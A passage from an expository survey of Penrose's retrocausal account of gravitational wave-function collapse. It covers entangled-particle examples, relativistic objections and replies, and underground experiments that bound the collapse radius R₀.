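The criterion helps Penrose against people who think the quantum state represents only knowledge, although they can reply that being certain of an answer is still only a state of knowledge. It does not show that the body was on the left from O onwards. Halfway through the superposition, nobody could have predicted with certainty that the body would end up there. Nor could anyone have relied on finding it on the left by measuring its position at that point, because the measurement would have caused its own collapse, perhaps to the right. One can ascertain the part of classical reality between O and Q* only afterwards.

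### Alice and Bob

Penrose's other main case concerns two entangled particles. Alice and Bob are space travellers. At O, each receives a sealed box containing one electron from a pair in the singlet state, and they travel far apart. To put numbers on the example, suppose they come to rest one light-hour from each other and synchronise their clocks. At noon, Alice asks her electron whether its spin is up, and the answer is no. At 12:30, Bob asks his electron the same question. Penrose reasons that Bob's electron already had its spin long before he asked:

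1. The pair began with a total spin of zero.
2. Alice's result means that her electron is down, so Bob's must be up.
3. Which moment on Bob's clock is simultaneous with Alice's measurement depends on the observer.
4. For an observer moving fast enough away from Bob, in the direction from him to Alice, that moment can be as close to 11:00 as one likes.
5. If Bob's electron is already up at some moment according to one observer, then it really is up at that moment.
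6. So Bob's electron was up from 11:00 onwards.

For an observer moving at three fifths of the speed of light, Alice's measurement happens when Bob's clock reads 11:24. At nine tenths of the speed of light the clock reads 11:06, and at 99% it reads just after 11:00. The limit is 11:00 because light leaving Bob then would reach Alice at noon. At 11:00 in the diagram, the past light cone of Alice's measurement crosses Bob's worldline, the line that traces his position through time. Hellwig and Kraus had already proposed in 1970 that a measurement changes the state along this cone, a rule that *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) calls formally retrocausal.

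Penrose doesn't state step 5, but his conclusion depends on it. If Bob's electron counted as settled only when every observer agreed that Alice had measured, it would be settled at 13:00, when light from her measurement reaches him. It would still be unsettled when he measures it at 12:30, so its state could not explain why he always gets the opposite result to hers. Penrose instead chooses the earliest moment, so that the electron is already up before Bob measures it.

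The same reasoning works with the roles reversed. Bob's "yes" at 12:30 means that Alice's electron is down, and the past light cone of his measurement crosses her worldline at 11:30. Her electron was therefore already down half an hour before she measured it, so she was bound to get a "no" at noon. Each result settles the earlier state of the other person's electron, and neither measurement is the original cause of the correlation. Penrose finds this "extremely peculiar" but sees no contradiction in it.

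He considers only the case in which both travellers measure along the same axis, but the account also gives the right odds when the axes differ by an angle θ. Alice's "no" leaves Bob's electron up along her axis. By the Born rule, Bob then gets "up" along his own axis with probability cos²(θ/2), the same as in ordinary quantum theory. Starting from Bob's result gives the same probability.

When the axes differ, however, repeating the argument as one could with the single body creates a problem. If Bob's electron had a state of its own at 11:00, then some observers will judge that Alice's had one too, down along her own axis, as early as 10:00. But Bob's result gives her electron a definite spin along his axis from 11:30. Between 11:30 and noon it would have definite spins along two axes, which no quantum state allows. The reasoning therefore has to stop at the light cone for the pair but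 continue to O for the single body, and Penrose gives no general rule for where to stop.

Alice cannot use any of this to send a message into the past. Suppose that at 11:15 Bob wants to know what she will do at noon. On Penrose's account his electron is already spin up, but no measurement can simply tell him its state. He can only ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the spin is up. Asking is itself a measurement, and his chance of a "yes" is one half whatever Alice later does. A "yes" lets him infer that she would get a "no" to the same question, but not whether she will measure at all or along which axis. The restriction to yes-or-no questions therefore prevents anyone from controlling the backward influence.

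### Penrose's own reservations

Penrose presents these conclusions cautiously. He writes that it "appears to be necessary to consider the possibility" that the body was on the left from O, and he calls the effects "seemingly" retro-causal. The entangled pair does not seem inconsistent to him, but he has not checked whether more complicated entangled states also avoid contradiction. He suggests this check as an exercise, points to experiments that entangle several photons, and says the exercise may either clarify or confuse the questions about quantum reality. It would matter because two particles give only two results to reconcile, but with three or more, each particle's earlier state must fit several distant measurements, which different observers place in different orders. He gives no equation for the backward step, so no one can yet work out what the proposal implies in such a case.

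In his closing remarks, Penrose confines the seemingly retro-causal effects to quantum reality, "which cannot actually be ascertained". This fits the case of Alice and Bob, because the state that Bob's electron has from 11:00 belongs to quantum reality. It fits the single body less well, because there the later collapse settles which branch was the *classical* reality. Perhaps Penrose means that nothing happens out of order within classical reality. The body moves left from O and continues smoothly, and only someone who also considers the right-hand branch would notice anything odd. He does allow that quantum reality affects the classical world indirectly, and his example is the violation of Bell's inequalities, which limit the correlations possible in any local theory.

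In this proposal, collapse influences the past without changing it. The body's classical history always ran to the left, because of a collapse that came later. The body never had an undecided classical past that the collapse replaced with a decided one.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Penrose was interested in backward influence long before he had this argument for it. *The Emperor's New Mind* briefly imagines that a future impression might affect a past action, but its remarks on time concern consciousness more than collapse. In a summary of the book for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) wrote that consciousness is the only known phenomenon for which time needs to flow. Modern physics, he said, describes a "static" space-time, except perhaps for the disputed behaviour of R. He was very puzzled by experiments by Hans Kornhuber and Benjamin Libet on when conscious feelings occur,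 and concluded that physics needs a radically different picture of space-time. He did not yet propose that a collapse settles where a body had been.

Penrose's 1992 argument about the lamp and the mirror also concerns the past, but it is about inference and would hold even if no measurement ever affected an earlier event.

By the 1990s Penrose was openly sympathetic to backward influence. Price and Wharton (2022) recount in *Why Entanglement?* that, at a workshop at the Royal Society in London, he drew a zigzag through time and joked that he could get away with it because he was already a Fellow. The French physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard had suggested the zigzag in the late 1940s. In his proposal, an influence might run from one particle's measurement back to the pair's common source and then forward to the other particle, with neither leg faster than light.

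In the version Price and Wharton defend, Alice's and Bob's choices of what to measure affect the particles at their source. Because of the uncertainty principle, the experimenters cannot detect this influence, so they cannot use it to send messages. In Penrose's account, the rule that one can confirm a quantum state but not ascertain it plays a similar role. The two accounts differ over what the quantum state is. Price and Wharton treat quantum theory as an imprecise description of a more definite underlying reality, whereas Penrose takes the state to be real and attributes the backward influence to its collapse.

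Penrose later coined the word "quanglement" for the connection between entangled particles. He used it in the title of his chapter "John Bell, state reduction, and quanglement" in *Quantum [Un]speakables*, a volume that American Scientist (2003) dates to 2002. He explained the idea further in *The Road to Reality* (2004), a long survey of physics. There he imagines measuring one particle of an entangled pair while a colleague on Titan, a moon of Saturn, measures the other. Observers can disagree about which measurement came first. Penrose therefore concludes that neither can be singled out as the one that causes the reduction and gives the other particle a state of its own, with the other measurement merely revealing it. He treats the two measurements equally and takes them to be linked by quanglement, which can be thought of as travelling equally well into the past or the future.

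Quanglement cannot carry information. It only restricts which combinations of results can occur and how often. *Is Bit It?* (2019) quotes Penrose as saying that no one can send an ordinary signal by quanglement alone. The reversible roles of Alice and Bob in the 2025 paper come from this earlier account. The paper adds a boundary, the past light cone, from which each particle has its new state, and the case of a single massive body whose classical history differs from its quantum one.

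In *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, Hameroff (2012) makes the much stronger claim that each objective reduction sends quantum information backward in classical time, and that the brain can use this information to control behaviour. Quanglement as Penrose describes it carries no information in either direction, so his account of it does not support Hameroff's claim.

In the abstract of his 2021 Perimeter Institute lecture, Penrose wrote that special as well as general relativity could point towards a solution to the problem of collapse. In the 2025 paper, general relativity gives the reason to expect a collapse, and special relativity gives the reason to date its outcome back to O. Penrose says in that paper that he alluded to the distinction between classical and quantum reality in his 2016 book *Fashion, Faith, and Fantasy*, but first spelt it out properly in the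 2022 chapter on Orch OR. That chapter already contained the two questions and called the 1935 criterion of reality "Einstein's dictum".

In October 2023 *Forbes* published an article by the journalist Andréa Morris based on interviews with Penrose. Mind Matters (2023) gives its title as "Testing A Time-Jumping, Multiverse-Killing, Consciousness-Spawning Theory Of Reality". Morris describes collapse as a process that jumps a particle back in time and kills off the other possibilities. Her description suggests that the past was first one way and then another, an implication the 2025 paper avoids. Penrose's own comments in the article are about the two realities. He says that quantum reality is "not so fixed in spacetime", and that the effect of one entangled particle on another is "more than instantaneous".

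Penrose also went further with Morris than he does in the paper, suggesting that conscious experience might take place in quantum reality and retroactively determine classical reality. He applied this idea to quick decisions in ping-pong. But he was still working out possible paradoxes, and he worried that others would speculate in ways that were "almost certainly wrong".

The one firm limit Penrose gave Morris was that the effect can happen only along the past light cone. The case of Alice and Bob fits this limit exactly, because Bob's electron acquires its state where the past light cone of Alice's measurement crosses his worldline. The single-body case is less clear, because the body's settled history begins at O, well inside the past light cone of the collapse, and the 2025 paper does not explain how the limit applies there.

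## Objections from relativity and from the theory of causation

K.-E. Hellwig and K. Kraus placed collapse on the past light cone of the measurement in 1970, long before Penrose, because they wanted a rule that is the same for every observer. A rule that changes the state "at the instant of measurement" favours one observer's definition of that instant, whereas all observers agree on light cones. Under their rule, a measurement at an event M changes the state everywhere outside M's past light cone. Polo-Gómez, Perche and Martín-Martínez (2025) point out in *State updates and useful qubits in relativistic quantum information* that only M's past and future light cones can serve as the boundary of this change without favouring an observer.

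A change along the future light cone can't account for the correlations on its own, although it seems more natural. Suppose Alice measures her electron at noon and Bob measures his at 12:30, one light-hour away. A change along her future light cone would reach his electron at 13:00, too late to explain his result. A change along her past light cone would reach it at 11:00, before Bob's measurement.

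Hellwig and Kraus showed that their rule gives the right probabilities for every measurement made in one place, but the rule has odd consequences for a particle whose state is spread over a wide region. If a detector finds the particle at M, the rule makes its state zero everywhere outside M's light cone, even at earlier times when the particle had a definite momentum and so no particular location. If an experimenter could check the momentum at such a time, the result would contradict the rule. According to Ghirardi's *Local measurements of nonlocal observables and the relativistic reduction process*, Hellwig and Kraus answered that nobody could check it. They followed Lev Landau and Rudolf Peierls, who had suggested in 1931 that relativity rules out measuring properties spread over distant places.

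### A joint test for the singlet state

Some joint measurements would allow signalling faster than light. Ghirardi's example, put in terms of spin, starts with two distant particles that are both "up". Just before noon, Alice either flips her particle or leaves it alone. At noon, someone measures the pair's total spin in the textbook way, and just afterwards Bob measures his particle. If Alice did nothing, the noon measurement changes nothing and Bob is certain to get "up". If she flipped her particle, the noon measurement leaves the pair in one of two entangled states, and Bob gets "down" half the time. If he got "down", he would know immediately that Alice had flipped her particle, however far away she was.

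Yakir Aharonov and David Albert showed in 1981 that relativity doesn't forbid every joint measurement. Their paper, *Can we make sense out of the measurement process*, describes ways to measure certain nonlocal properties at a definite time without violating causality. One of their tests checks whether two distant particles are in the singlet state. In Ghirardi's simplified version, the test for a single axis works like this:

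1. An experimenter prepares two probes, each with three possible readings, in the entangled state (|0, 0⟩ + |+1, −1⟩ + |−1, +1⟩)/√3. One probe goes to Alice and the other to Bob.
2. Each probe interacts with the electron beside it. An electron with spin up moves the reading down by one, and an electron with spin down moves it up by one. The readings form a circle, so one step up from +1 is −1.
3. If the spins are opposite, one probe steps down and the other steps up. The three terms change places and the probes' state stays the same.
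4. If both spins are up, the probes end in (|−1, −1⟩ + |0, +1⟩ + |+1, 0⟩)/√3. If both are down, every sign is reversed.
5. Alice and Bob send their readings to a common place. A total of zero means that the spins were opposite, and any other total means that they were parallel.

Each reading is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1 in every case, so neither traveller learns anything about a single electron, and the entanglement survives. Three pairs of probes can test three perpendicular axes, and only the singlet passes all three tests. The procedure leaves a singlet unchanged but disturbs other states, so it can't carry Alice's signal to Bob.

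Suppose that Alice and Bob run the test at 11:15, and Alice measures her electron at noon. Quantum theory predicts that the pair will pass every time. But under the Hellwig–Kraus rule, the singlet ended at 11:00, when Bob's electron acquired a definite spin, and a pair in which one electron has a definite spin passes at most half the time. Repeating the test at 11:30 and 11:45 would give the same result. Moving observers could also run it along their own lines of simultaneity, and each group would find that the singlet lasted until Alice's measurement in its own frame. Aharonov and Albert concluded that no version of collapse satisfies relativity.

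### Replies in defence of the past light cone

Mould (1999), in *A defense of Hellwig-Kraus reductions*, replies that Aharonov and Albert confuse an interaction with a measurement. The probes determine no result until someone combines their readings. If the probes interact with the electrons at 11:15, both readings can reach the midpoint no earlier than 11:45, even at the speed of light. Mould holds that collapse happens when an observer looks at the combined result, and that it happens along the past light cone of that observation. The test therefore gives no reason to believe in collapse along a surface of simultaneity.

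Mould's reply requires an observer who stands outside the physical system, and he suspects that consciousness is involved. Penrose would reject that, but he could keep the geometry without the observer. The probes could be far too light to reach his gravitational threshold, so collapse would not happen until a heavier device displayed the combined reading.

Mould also answers Oliver Cohen and Basil Hiley, who objected in 1995 that the rule reduces a two-particle state before anyone has measured either particle, "which seems absurd". Mould replies that correlations already act across distance, so they may act across time too, provided that they don't extend into the past light cone of the measurement itself. This defends Penrose's account of Alice and Bob but not his account of a single body, whose settled history runs back to O, inside the past light cone of the collapse.

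Berg (1998), in *Relativistic Quantum Field Theory with a Physical State Vector*, agrees that Aharonov and Albert's devices measure nothing until they feed a detector. In Berg's picture, detectors collapse the state along past light cones in a definite order, even when relativity assigns no order in time to the measurements. No experiment could reveal this order, and Berg warns against taking the picture literally.

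Berg also argues that Hellwig and Kraus's own version is inconsistent. If Alice and Bob measure along perpendicular axes, then under the rule each electron acquires a definite spin along the *other* traveller's axis before its own measurement. Berg imagines devices that copy both spins beforehand and send the copies to a third detector. If the electrons had those spins, the detector would find both every time, but quantum theory gives only one chance in four.

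This argument leaves out the effect of the copying. A device that copies the spin of Alice's electron along Bob's axis disturbs the electron, so her later result no longer implies that Bob's has the opposite spin. Once this disturbance is included, the rule gives the correct odds. Finkelstein (2000), in *Property Attribution and the Projection Postulate in Relativistic Quantum Theory*, shows that this holds generally. One can pick any worldline and apply the reductions in the order that their past light cones cross it. The results match standard quantum theory for any set of local measurements, including Aharonov and Albert's test, because operations in distant places give the same final state in either order.

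No experiment therefore contradicts the Hellwig–Kraus rule. The singlet test is a problem only for someone who, like Penrose, thinks the state given by the rule describes what is really there.

### Whether Penrose's two realities escape the objection

Penrose doesn't discuss the singlet test, and these replies predate his paper by more than two decades, so the argument here is an inference from his criterion. He counts a quantum state as real if one can predict with certainty that a measurement testing for that state will give "yes", and the measurement does not disturb the system.

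Suppose Alice's probe interacts at 11:50 and Bob's at 12:15. These events are simultaneous for some observer, since light could not travel from one to the other. Nobody has disturbed the pair, so the test is certain to confirm the singlet, and by Penrose's criterion the singlet is real. When Alice gets her "no" at noon, she can predict with certainty that Bob would find his electron's spin to be up if he measured it at 12:15. By the same criterion, that definite spin is also real, but an electron with a definite spin of its own can't be half of a singlet.

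The distinction between classical and quantum reality doesn't remove the conflict. Penrose places both the spin of Bob's electron and the singlet in quantum reality. If Penrose moved the spin to classical reality, as he does with the path of the single body, Bob should be able to ascertain it, but Bob can't.

Penrose could reply, correctly, that each result is certain only if nobody performs the other test. Measuring the spin destroys the singlet, and the singlet test disturbs the match between the two electrons from the moment the first probe interacts until the second does. But then what is real at Bob's location depends on which test someone carries out, perhaps a light-hour away. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen considered this kind of reply in 1935 and thought no reasonable definition of reality could permit it. A believer in backward influence can permit it, because on that view later choices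 help settle earlier facts. Penrose would then have a coherent position, but he could no longer use the 1935 criterion to say which state a system has when nobody tests it.

### A predetermined result or a selected past

Polo-Gómez and colleagues argue that updating the state along the past light cone commits one to assigning the result to the pair's whole history, provided that nobody made an incompatible measurement earlier. Suppose that Alice's "no" at noon means that Bob's electron is already up at 11:15. Then a measurement of Alice's electron along the same axis at, say, 11:10 could only have given "no", so her electron was already down before she measured it. Repeating this argument extends the result to the rest of the pair's history.

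They see two ways to understand this. The result may have been predetermined, or the whole universe, including its past, may have been *post-selected*, which means keeping only the histories that agree with the result. Suppose Alice and Bob share 1,000 pairs and discard every pair for which she gets "yes". In the 500 or so that remain, measuring Bob's electron at any earlier time would also have given "up". Alice only chose which electrons to count, and nothing acted on them. Either way, they write, the update "loses its meaning as a physical process" that turns one state into another.

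Penrose would answer that the result was determined early *because* of the later collapse. That makes it hard to say what collapse does. With the single body, nothing in classical reality changes at Q, and only the other branch, in quantum reality, ends. He needs this event to be physical, since gravity is supposed to cause it at a definite time.

Polo-Gómez and colleagues propose keeping one description for measurements on Alice's particle alone, another for measurements on Bob's alone, and a joint one for results that somebody will later compare. After Alice's "no", the joint description contains Bob's "up", but Bob's individual description stays at even odds until light from her measurement reaches him at 13:00. The scheme reproduces the quantum correlations for every pair of axes, and no description changes before the relevant information could arrive. It tracks what an observer at each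 location can predict, but it doesn't explain what makes the results agree, which is what Penrose wants to know.

### What a nearby mass would feel

Gravity makes the problem worse, because a gravitational field could reveal a hidden state. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, dated November 2026, Samuel Fedida and Adrian Kent develop a theory in which gravity stays classical and the field at each place responds to the average energy of matter in the local quantum state. They ask where in space-time a measurement should change that state, and find that changing it on the measurement's past light cone would allow faster-than-light signals.

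To see why, replace the electrons with two small bodies, each in a superposition of the left and right sides of its box, entangled so that they always turn up on opposite sides. Bob hangs a test mass in the middle of his box. As long as his body is in both places, the average pull on the test mass is zero. If Alice is going to measure at noon, the past-light-cone rule puts Bob's body on one side from 11:00, and the test mass starts to move. If she isn't, the test mass stays where it is. So by watching the test mass just after 11:00, Bob can tell whether Alice will measure at noon.

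He can't warn her in time, because a message sent after 11:00 arrives after noon. But he could use a second entangled pair, measuring his half at 11:01 only if his test mass has moved. If he did, Alice's test mass would respond from 10:01. She would know nearly two hours in advance whether she was going to measure at noon, and could do the opposite.

Fedida and Kent find that instantaneous collapse allows faster-than-light signals in their theory too, so they let each collapse affect the field only along its future light cone. Their result doesn't directly refute Penrose, since he doesn't say that gravity responds to an average. But he needs to say what gravity responds to before collapse, and there are three plausible answers.

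Suppose that the test mass responds to classical reality. If the body was on the left from O onwards, the test mass is pulled towards the left-hand position from the start. In the earlier example, the body is a 1-micrometre water drop with two positions 10 micrometres apart. Let the test mass be a 10-micrometre drop whose centre is 12 micrometres from one position and 22 from the other. If the experimenter knows where the test drop is to within a micrometre, the difference in the momentum it gains from the two possible pulls exceeds the least possible uncertainty in its momentum after about 0.01 seconds. By 0.08 seconds, when collapse is due, the difference is nearly nine times that uncertainty. An experimenter could therefore, in principle, read the result before collapse and then bring the branches back together, so that the collapse that was supposed to settle the result would never happen.

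If the test mass instead responds to the average of the two positions, its motion doesn't show in advance which position the body will take. But the gravitational field then jumps when the body collapses, and Penrose wants classical space-time to have no such jump.

The remaining possibility is that each branch has its own field. The test mass then joins the superposition, pulled in opposite directions in the two branches. Looking at it early is a measurement with even odds of either result, and doesn't reveal in advance a collapse that would otherwise have come later. Penrose's paper points to this answer, because it puts space-time into a superposition. This is the safest of the three answers, but it means the settled past has no gravitational effect that could be detected before collapse. Until collapse, the test mass would behave just as it would if gravity were quantised in the ordinary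 way.

### Other ways to fit collapse into relativity

Penrose's conclusion assumes that a state belongs to a single place and moment. Aharonov and Albert dropped this assumption in 1984 and assigned a state to each complete surface of simultaneity, flat or curved. The state on a surface takes account of every measurement before that surface. If the collapse of the body in Penrose's example is a single event, every surface passes either before or after it. Both branches are present on surfaces before the collapse, and only the left-hand one is present on surfaces after it. The absurdities Penrose describes, such as a body that might vanish, come from combining facts that belong to different surfaces and don't occur on any single one.

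Finkelstein shows that the Hellwig–Kraus rule is a special case of this scheme. Assigning a state to a single event, such as Bob's electron at 12:15, requires choosing a surface through that event. With the event's future light cone, Alice's noon measurement counts and the electron is up, while with its past light cone, her measurement doesn't count and the electron is undecided. Both choices treat all observers alike and lead to the same predictions. Penrose needs the premise that an electron which is up according to one observer is simply up, but nothing in relativity or in quantum theory's predictions supports it.

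The disadvantage is that a state which depends on a surface doesn't specify what is present at a given place. Relativistic collapse models add this information. Roderich Tumulka's 2006 model covers particles that don't interact and treats matter as made of "flashes", the point events at which collapses are centred. It gives the probability of a whole pattern of flashes without specifying which of two distant flashes came first.

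In *Matter Density and Relativistic Models of Wave Function Collapse*, Bedingham, Dürr and colleagues (2013) instead treat matter as spread continuously. The density at an event depends on the quantum state along that event's past light cone, so a distant collapse can change it only after light could have arrived. In their example, a particle is in a superposition of two distant places, and a detector at one of them finds nothing. At the other place, the density stays at half the particle's mass until light arrives from the detector, and then rises to the full amount. A second detector there is certain to fire even before the light arrives, because the nonlocal law for the quantum state ensures that exactly one detector fires.

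For Penrose's water drop, this would mean that after the right-hand branch had gone, the left-hand side held only half the drop's mass for about 33 femtoseconds. The total mass would depend on the surface along which it was added up. Bedingham and colleagues accept this because every measurement still gives a consistent result. Penrose avoids it by proposing that collapse rewrites up to 0.08 seconds of history. However, the Bedingham model includes faster-than-light influence, as Bell's theorem requires of it. These relativistic models show that real collapse doesn't have to settle the past, but they don't yet include gravity and aren't a finished theory.

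Theories without collapse, such as many worlds and Bohm's theory, avoid the difficulty because no branch ends at Q. But the usual version of Bohm's theory needs a hidden standard of simultaneity for entangled particles.

### Whether it is causation at all

Bob's odds do not depend on anything Alice does. Suppose that she measures along an axis at an angle θ to his. Half the time she gets "up", which leaves his electron down along her axis, and he then gets "up" along his own axis with probability sin²(θ/2). The other half of the time she gets "down", and his probability is cos²(θ/2). Overall, his chance of "up" is

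½ sin²(θ/2) + ½ cos²(θ/2) = ½,

which is also his chance if she doesn't measure.

| Angle between the axes | Bob's chance of "up" when Alice gets "up" | When Alice gets "down" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 60° | ¼ | ¾ | ½ |
| 90° | ½ | ½ | ½ |

According to Mould, Bob's result depends on Alice's result, which physicists call outcome dependence, but not on her decision to measure, which they call parameter independence.

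On a widely held philosophical view, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Alice's choice of axis doesn't change Bob's odds, so by that standard it has no effect on his results. But it may affect his electron's earlier state, which he can't observe. In Penrose's account, the electron has a definite spin along whichever axis Alice later chooses, so a different choice at noon would have meant a different state at 11:15. If that earlier state is real, this is backward causation. If the state is only a summary of what one can predict, it is an inference about the past, and her choice has not affected the past.

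The case for backward causation is weaker with the single body, where nobody chooses anything. Penrose explains the body's leftward path by the later collapse, but one could just as well explain the collapse by the path. Perhaps the body took the left-hand path by chance at O and the collapse merely removed the other branch. That would resemble Bohm's theory, which also combines a single definite history with a quantum state that contains both branches. Without an equation for the backward step, Penrose's account does not yet give a reason to prefer the backward explanation to the forward one. With entangled particles, Bell's theorem limits the forward explanation, because the particles could not simply have carried their results from O without some influence faster than light.

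### Paradoxical loops

The philosopher Max Black gave the standard argument against backward causation in 1956. If a later event is supposed to cause an earlier one, someone could wait to see whether the earlier event happens, then try to prevent the later one if it does or bring it about if it doesn't. Succeeding would break the supposed connection between the two events. Philosophers call this "bilking" the cause.

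For Alice and Bob, the past light cone rules out the simplest form of bilking, because any warning from Bob would reach Alice too late. It doesn't rule out bilking for the single body, because that body's past is settled back to O and someone standing beside it would have ample time to intervene.

Huw Price gives a more general defence, which develops an idea of Michael Dummett's. Bilking works only if one can find out, without disturbing the earlier event, whether it has happened. In quantum theory one often can't. An experimenter who looks to see which branch the body is on causes a collapse at that moment, which replaces the later event that was supposed to be the cause. Penrose's rule that a quantum state can be confirmed but not ascertained blocks bilking in the same way. The defence holds only if every way of looking counts as such a disturbance. It would fail if a gravitational field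 showed the settled state before collapse, so it depends on how the test mass behaves.

### Fine-tuning

Another objection is that even if the influence is consistent, it is unclear why nobody can detect it. In 2015 the physicists Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens pointed out that a causal connection should normally leave a statistical trace. If Alice's choice of axis affects the earlier state of Bob's electron, and that state affects his results, then her choice should normally change his odds. The only reason it doesn't is that the two terms in the sum above balance exactly. Suppose that Alice's results came out "up" 51% of the time, whichever axis she chose, and still left Bob's electron with the opposite spin. Bob would then get "up" 49% of the time when she used his axis, and 51% when she turned her device upside down. With ten thousand pairs he could tell which she had done. Wood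 and Spekkens proved that every classical causal explanation of the violations of Bell's inequalities needs such a balance, including explanations in which influences travel faster than light. The objection therefore gives no special reason to prefer faster-than-light influences to backward causation.

The physicist Ken Wharton and several colleagues replied in 2016 that a balance is suspicious only if nothing explains it. They varied the one adjustable parameter in a retrocausal model. The model's probabilities departed from those of quantum theory, but Alice still couldn't send a signal, because a symmetry in the model prevented it. The singlet state looks the same from every direction, so Alice's two results must be equally likely along any axis. This is a good answer for the singlet, but less symmetrical entangled states also prevent signalling, and a retrocausal theory has to explain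 those as well.

The philosopher of physics Roderick Sutherland has worked out a retrocausal theory in more detail. In his version of Bohm's theory, published in 2008, a particle between two measurements depends on both an initial state ψᵢ and a final state ψ_f, which the later measurement supplies. Its density at each place is

ρ = Re(ψ_f* ψᵢ / ⟨f|i⟩),

where ⟨f|i⟩ measures the overlap of the two states. Nobody knows the later result in advance, so an experimenter has to average over all the possible ones, each weighted by its Born probability |⟨f|i⟩|². The average is |ψᵢ|², the ordinary quantum prediction, in which the later measurement doesn't appear. The backward influence therefore disappears from the statistics for a mathematical reason. The theory has problems of its own, since ρ can be negative for some combinations of states, but it gives an explicit law for how a later measurement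 affects an earlier position.

Penrose's proposal prevents signalling only because it takes the Born rule from standard quantum theory, and his planned changes to that theory could allow signalling. He suggests that the states that survive collapse come from the Schrödinger–Newton equation, which is nonlinear. Fedida and Kent review an argument by the physicist Nicolas Gisin that nonlinear changes to quantum theory generally allow signals faster than light if they include no randomness. Their own theory avoids this by letting matter respond only to collapses in its past light cone, but Penrose can't adopt that restriction and keep his backward step. Even without the nonlinear equation, Alice could send Bob messages if the results of collapse departed from the Born probabilities while his electron stayed opposite to hers, as in the 51% example.

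## Experiments on gravitational and backward collapse

Nobody has yet kept a heavy enough body in two places at once for long enough to test whether it collapses when Penrose's formula predicts. Physicists have instead looked for faint radiation from ordinary matter, a side effect of collapse in Diósi's model. Penrose says his own proposal does not predict this radiation.

### Why random collapse should heat matter

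By the uncertainty principle, a collapse that narrows the range of a particle's possible positions widens the range of its possible momenta. In Diósi's model this happens to every particle all the time, as if each were being kicked at random. The kicks have no preferred direction, so the average momentum stays the same, but the average squared momentum keeps growing. Kinetic energy grows with it, so matter should slowly warm up.

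The strength of the effect depends on R₀, the distance over which the model smears out each particle's mass. A smaller R₀ makes collapses sharper and their kicks to particles stronger, and the heating rate varies as 1/R₀³. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, estimate that with an R₀ of 10⁻¹⁵ m, about the size of a proton, a gas would warm by a ten-thousandth of a degree per second, or about nine degrees a day, which does not happen. According to McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, critics pointed out in 1990 that the original model, which used a nuclear size for R₀, would also make matter detectably radioactive. After that, R₀ became an adjustable number for experiments to constrain.

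Heating is not the cleanest test, because some form of friction might drain the energy away and hold the temperature steady. Bahrami, Smirne and Bassi (2014), in *Gravity and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, added friction of this sort to the model and found that it still contradicted known facts, unless R₀ was artificially large or the model applied only to massive systems. Radiation is harder to avoid. An electric charge emits light whenever it accelerates, and the jostling continues even at a steady temperature. The predicted number of photons per second, per unit of angular frequency ω, is

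dΓ/dω = 2Ge²N²Nₐ / (3π^(3/2) ε₀c³R₀³ω),

where e is the charge of a proton, N the number of protons in each nucleus, Nₐ the number of atoms, ε₀ the electric constant and c the speed of light. The factor N² applies to photons whose wavelength is longer than a nucleus but shorter than an atom. At those wavelengths all the protons in a nucleus radiate in step, so the 32 protons of a germanium nucleus emit 1,024 times as much as a single proton would. The electrons are too far apart to radiate in step. They add much less, and Donadi and colleagues leave them out to be cautious.

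### The Gran Sasso search

Donadi and colleagues looked for these photons in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under enough rock to cut cosmic rays by a factor of almost a million. Their detector was a germanium crystal 8 cm wide and 8 cm long, inside copper and lead shielding, with another 62 kg of very pure copper around it. The model predicts radiation from matter in any state, so no part of the apparatus had to be in a large superposition, and the crystal and the metal around it also served as the source of the predicted photons.

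The detector recorded 576 events with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts in about 62 days of data. A simulation of the known radioactivity predicted 506. The surplus of 70 was too small to count as a discovery, but the analysis allowed for it when estimating how much collapse radiation the data could contain. For this apparatus, the expected number of collapse photons was 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ divided by R₀³. With 95% probability, that expected number is below about 114, so R₀ exceeds 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m.

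Penrose sets R₀ equal to the spread of each nucleus's quantum state. In a germanium crystal at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹² m, roughly an eleventh of the lower bound. Because the radiation depends on the cube of R₀, this value implies about 140,000 collapse photons in a detector that recorded 576 events of all kinds. The experiment therefore excludes, by a wide margin, Diósi's dynamics combined with Penrose's value for R₀.

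The 2021 paper went further and concluded that Penrose's proposal was ruled out "in the present formulation". It argued that Diósi's equation follows if a superposition has the lifetime ħ/E_G and decays without memory, like a radioactive nucleus. Penrose had assumed a decay without memory in his 2018 paper with Howl and Fuentes. Curceanu and colleagues, who include three of the 2021 authors, now write that the experiment did not test Penrose's lifetime formula, because his argument alone does not predict any radiation.

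### Stronger limits, and the versions that survive

Later searches have raised the bound. The current record comes from XENONnT, a dark matter detector, also at Gran Sasso, that contains 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched its data for X-rays with wavelengths about the width of an atom. At those wavelengths, radiation from the electrons partly cancels radiation from the oppositely charged nucleus, and this was the first search to account for this effect. It found no significant excess.

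| Experiment | Exposure | Photon energies | Lower bound on R₀ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | about 62 days, germanium detector | 1,000–3,800 keV | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | 37.5 kilogram-years of germanium | 19–100 keV | 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| XENONnT, 2025 | 1.16 tonne-years of xenon | 1–140 keV | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

The Majorana figure includes a later correction, and Curceanu and colleagues have converted it to the same numerical convention as the other two.

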